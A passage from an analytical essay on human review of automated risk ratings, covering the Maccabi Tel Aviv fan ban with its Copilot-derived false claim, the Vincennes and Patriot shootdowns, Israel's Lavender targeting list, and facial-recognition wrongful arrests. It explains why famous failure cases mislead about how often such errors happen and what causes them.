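Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the fans' behavior had influenced the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them. The errors about Amsterdam support his conclusion, because they all made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. Simple carelessness should also have produced some errors that made the fans look less dangerous. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee agreed with Cooke in its report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

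Officers may have failed to check Copilot's answer. Accepting it because it suited them would be selective adherence, but Cooke did not say they did this. The sentence about West Ham contains only the claim that the match took place, so it hardly adds to the case against the fans. The force had also first planned to admit the visiting fans and changed its mind after an online meeting with Dutch police on October 1, so any bias probably developed during the planning.

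It is also uncertain how much AI influenced the ban. The fictitious match appeared in writing eight days after the group made its original decision, but the Home Affairs Committee found that a letter of October 10 from a senior officer to the group already contained some information from an AI search. Cooke found that the oral briefing on October 16 did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind. On October 24 the group was supposed to consider the whole question afresh, and by then it had the false claims.

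The force kept such poor records that investigators had trouble establishing any of this. Nobody recorded the meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and threw the notes away. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice told the committee that AI was not the source of the fictitious match, attributing it first to "social media scraping" and then to a Google search. He later corrected this. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that staff had not initially told Guildford about it.

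It is also impossible to know whether the force's overall rating was too high, because the visiting fans never came. Cooke and the committee both accept that the match was high-risk, partly because people in Birmingham had threatened the fans. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

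### Correct data that a crew misread

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that radar tracking and other data recorded by the ship's AEGIS combat system showed an airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members had identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending.

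Fogarty suggested that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain had only minutes to decide, and the airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

Fogarty also found that the military signal one operator reported had probably come from a different aircraft, still on the ground at the airport. Later analysts have suggested that the reports of a descent also came from a different aircraft. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received data on that aircraft instead. If so, the design of the system was partly at fault, even though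 its radar data were correct.

The shooting is a standard example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, though it only partly fits that description. AEGIS displayed the aircraft's height, speed and signals, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The system gave the captain no risk score and did not advise him to hold fire. The crew in effect made a mistaken upward override, because they treated the airliner as more dangerous than the data implied. But the captain did not knowingly dismiss the data, because he trusted colleagues who had reported them wrongly.

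During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted wrong output from it. In March, the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane, but nobody was hurt.

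The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticized the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust it. It also found faults in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and a base-rate problem much like the one at the hypothetical port. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within range of some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly plane, while crews engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Even a very low error rate could therefore lead to several deaths.

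The Vincennes and Patriot cases show that people can die whether procedures favor the crew's judgment, as the Navy's did, or the machine's output, as the Army's did. They don't show which approach is safer, because that depends on how many aircraft each kind of crew correctly left alone.

### Brief approval of ratings of people

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

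At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The sources also said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were mistakes. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these. It would identify a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

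The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify every target. The two sides therefore disagree about whether there was a rating to review and how carefully officers reviewed it. Neither has published approval records that would settle the matter, such as the time spent on each name or the number of names that officers rejected.

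Some of the evidence implicates commanders more than reviewers or software. Abraham's sources said that the number of people on the list depended on where the military set the threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people score 90 or more and 5 percent of them are not militants, while another 10,000 score between 80 and 89 and 30 percent of them are not. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list but raise the number of people wrongly listed from 500 to 3,500. Reviewers who were just as careful as before, spending the same 20 seconds on each name, would let through far more mistakes.

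A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that an order issued on October 7, 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said it had acted lawfully. Under an order like this, a reviewer who identified every militant correctly could still approve strikes that killed many civilians.

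### Why these cases mislead about frequency

A list of wrongful arrests includes only people whose matches police accepted, so it can't show how often detectives reject wrong matches. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in which facial recognition played a part. Those arrests would suggest that review is almost worthless if they came from 32 wrong matches, half of which detectives accepted, but that it nearly always works if they came from 16,000, of which detectives accepted one in a thousand.

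The count of 16 is probably too low. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes. A person arrested in such a case may never find out that software was involved.

Baltimore County is unusual because the rough number of alerts is known. Its schools had received thousands of gun alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. Readers who know only about Allen would greatly underestimate how often the review process works. But the figure covers only alerts, so it does not show how many guns the software missed.

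Some errors are also much more likely to become known than others. A person whom police wrongly arrest can complain, and the loss of an airliner makes news everywhere. A cargo officer who mistakenly waives the examination of a container full of weapons may never learn of the mistake. The American airport case, in which a supervisor left a low rating in place, became known only through a whistleblower. In Spain, official reports include women whose partners killed them after police rated them low-risk, while the far larger number of others rated low-risk who came to no harm attract no attention. Famous cases therefore can't show whether officials more often rate risk too high or too low.

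Correct overrides are even less visible. The West Fargo department's decision not to pursue Lipps is public knowledge only because Fargo's department acted on the match.

Case reports can mislead about causes too. An investigator who knows a decision ended badly will look for haste, missing notes and strong expectations, and will often find them. Suppose officers rushed 80 percent of the decisions that went wrong. That would be good evidence against rushing if they rushed only 20 percent of all decisions, but no evidence if they rushed 80 percent of all decisions.

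An investigator has to examine ordinary cases as well as failures to separate these possibilities. This might be feasible in Fargo. West Fargo police say they received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use their facial recognition software, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. An auditor who traced each request could find out how many matches Fargo's detectives accepted, what they checked before accepting them, and how many of the matches were wrong.
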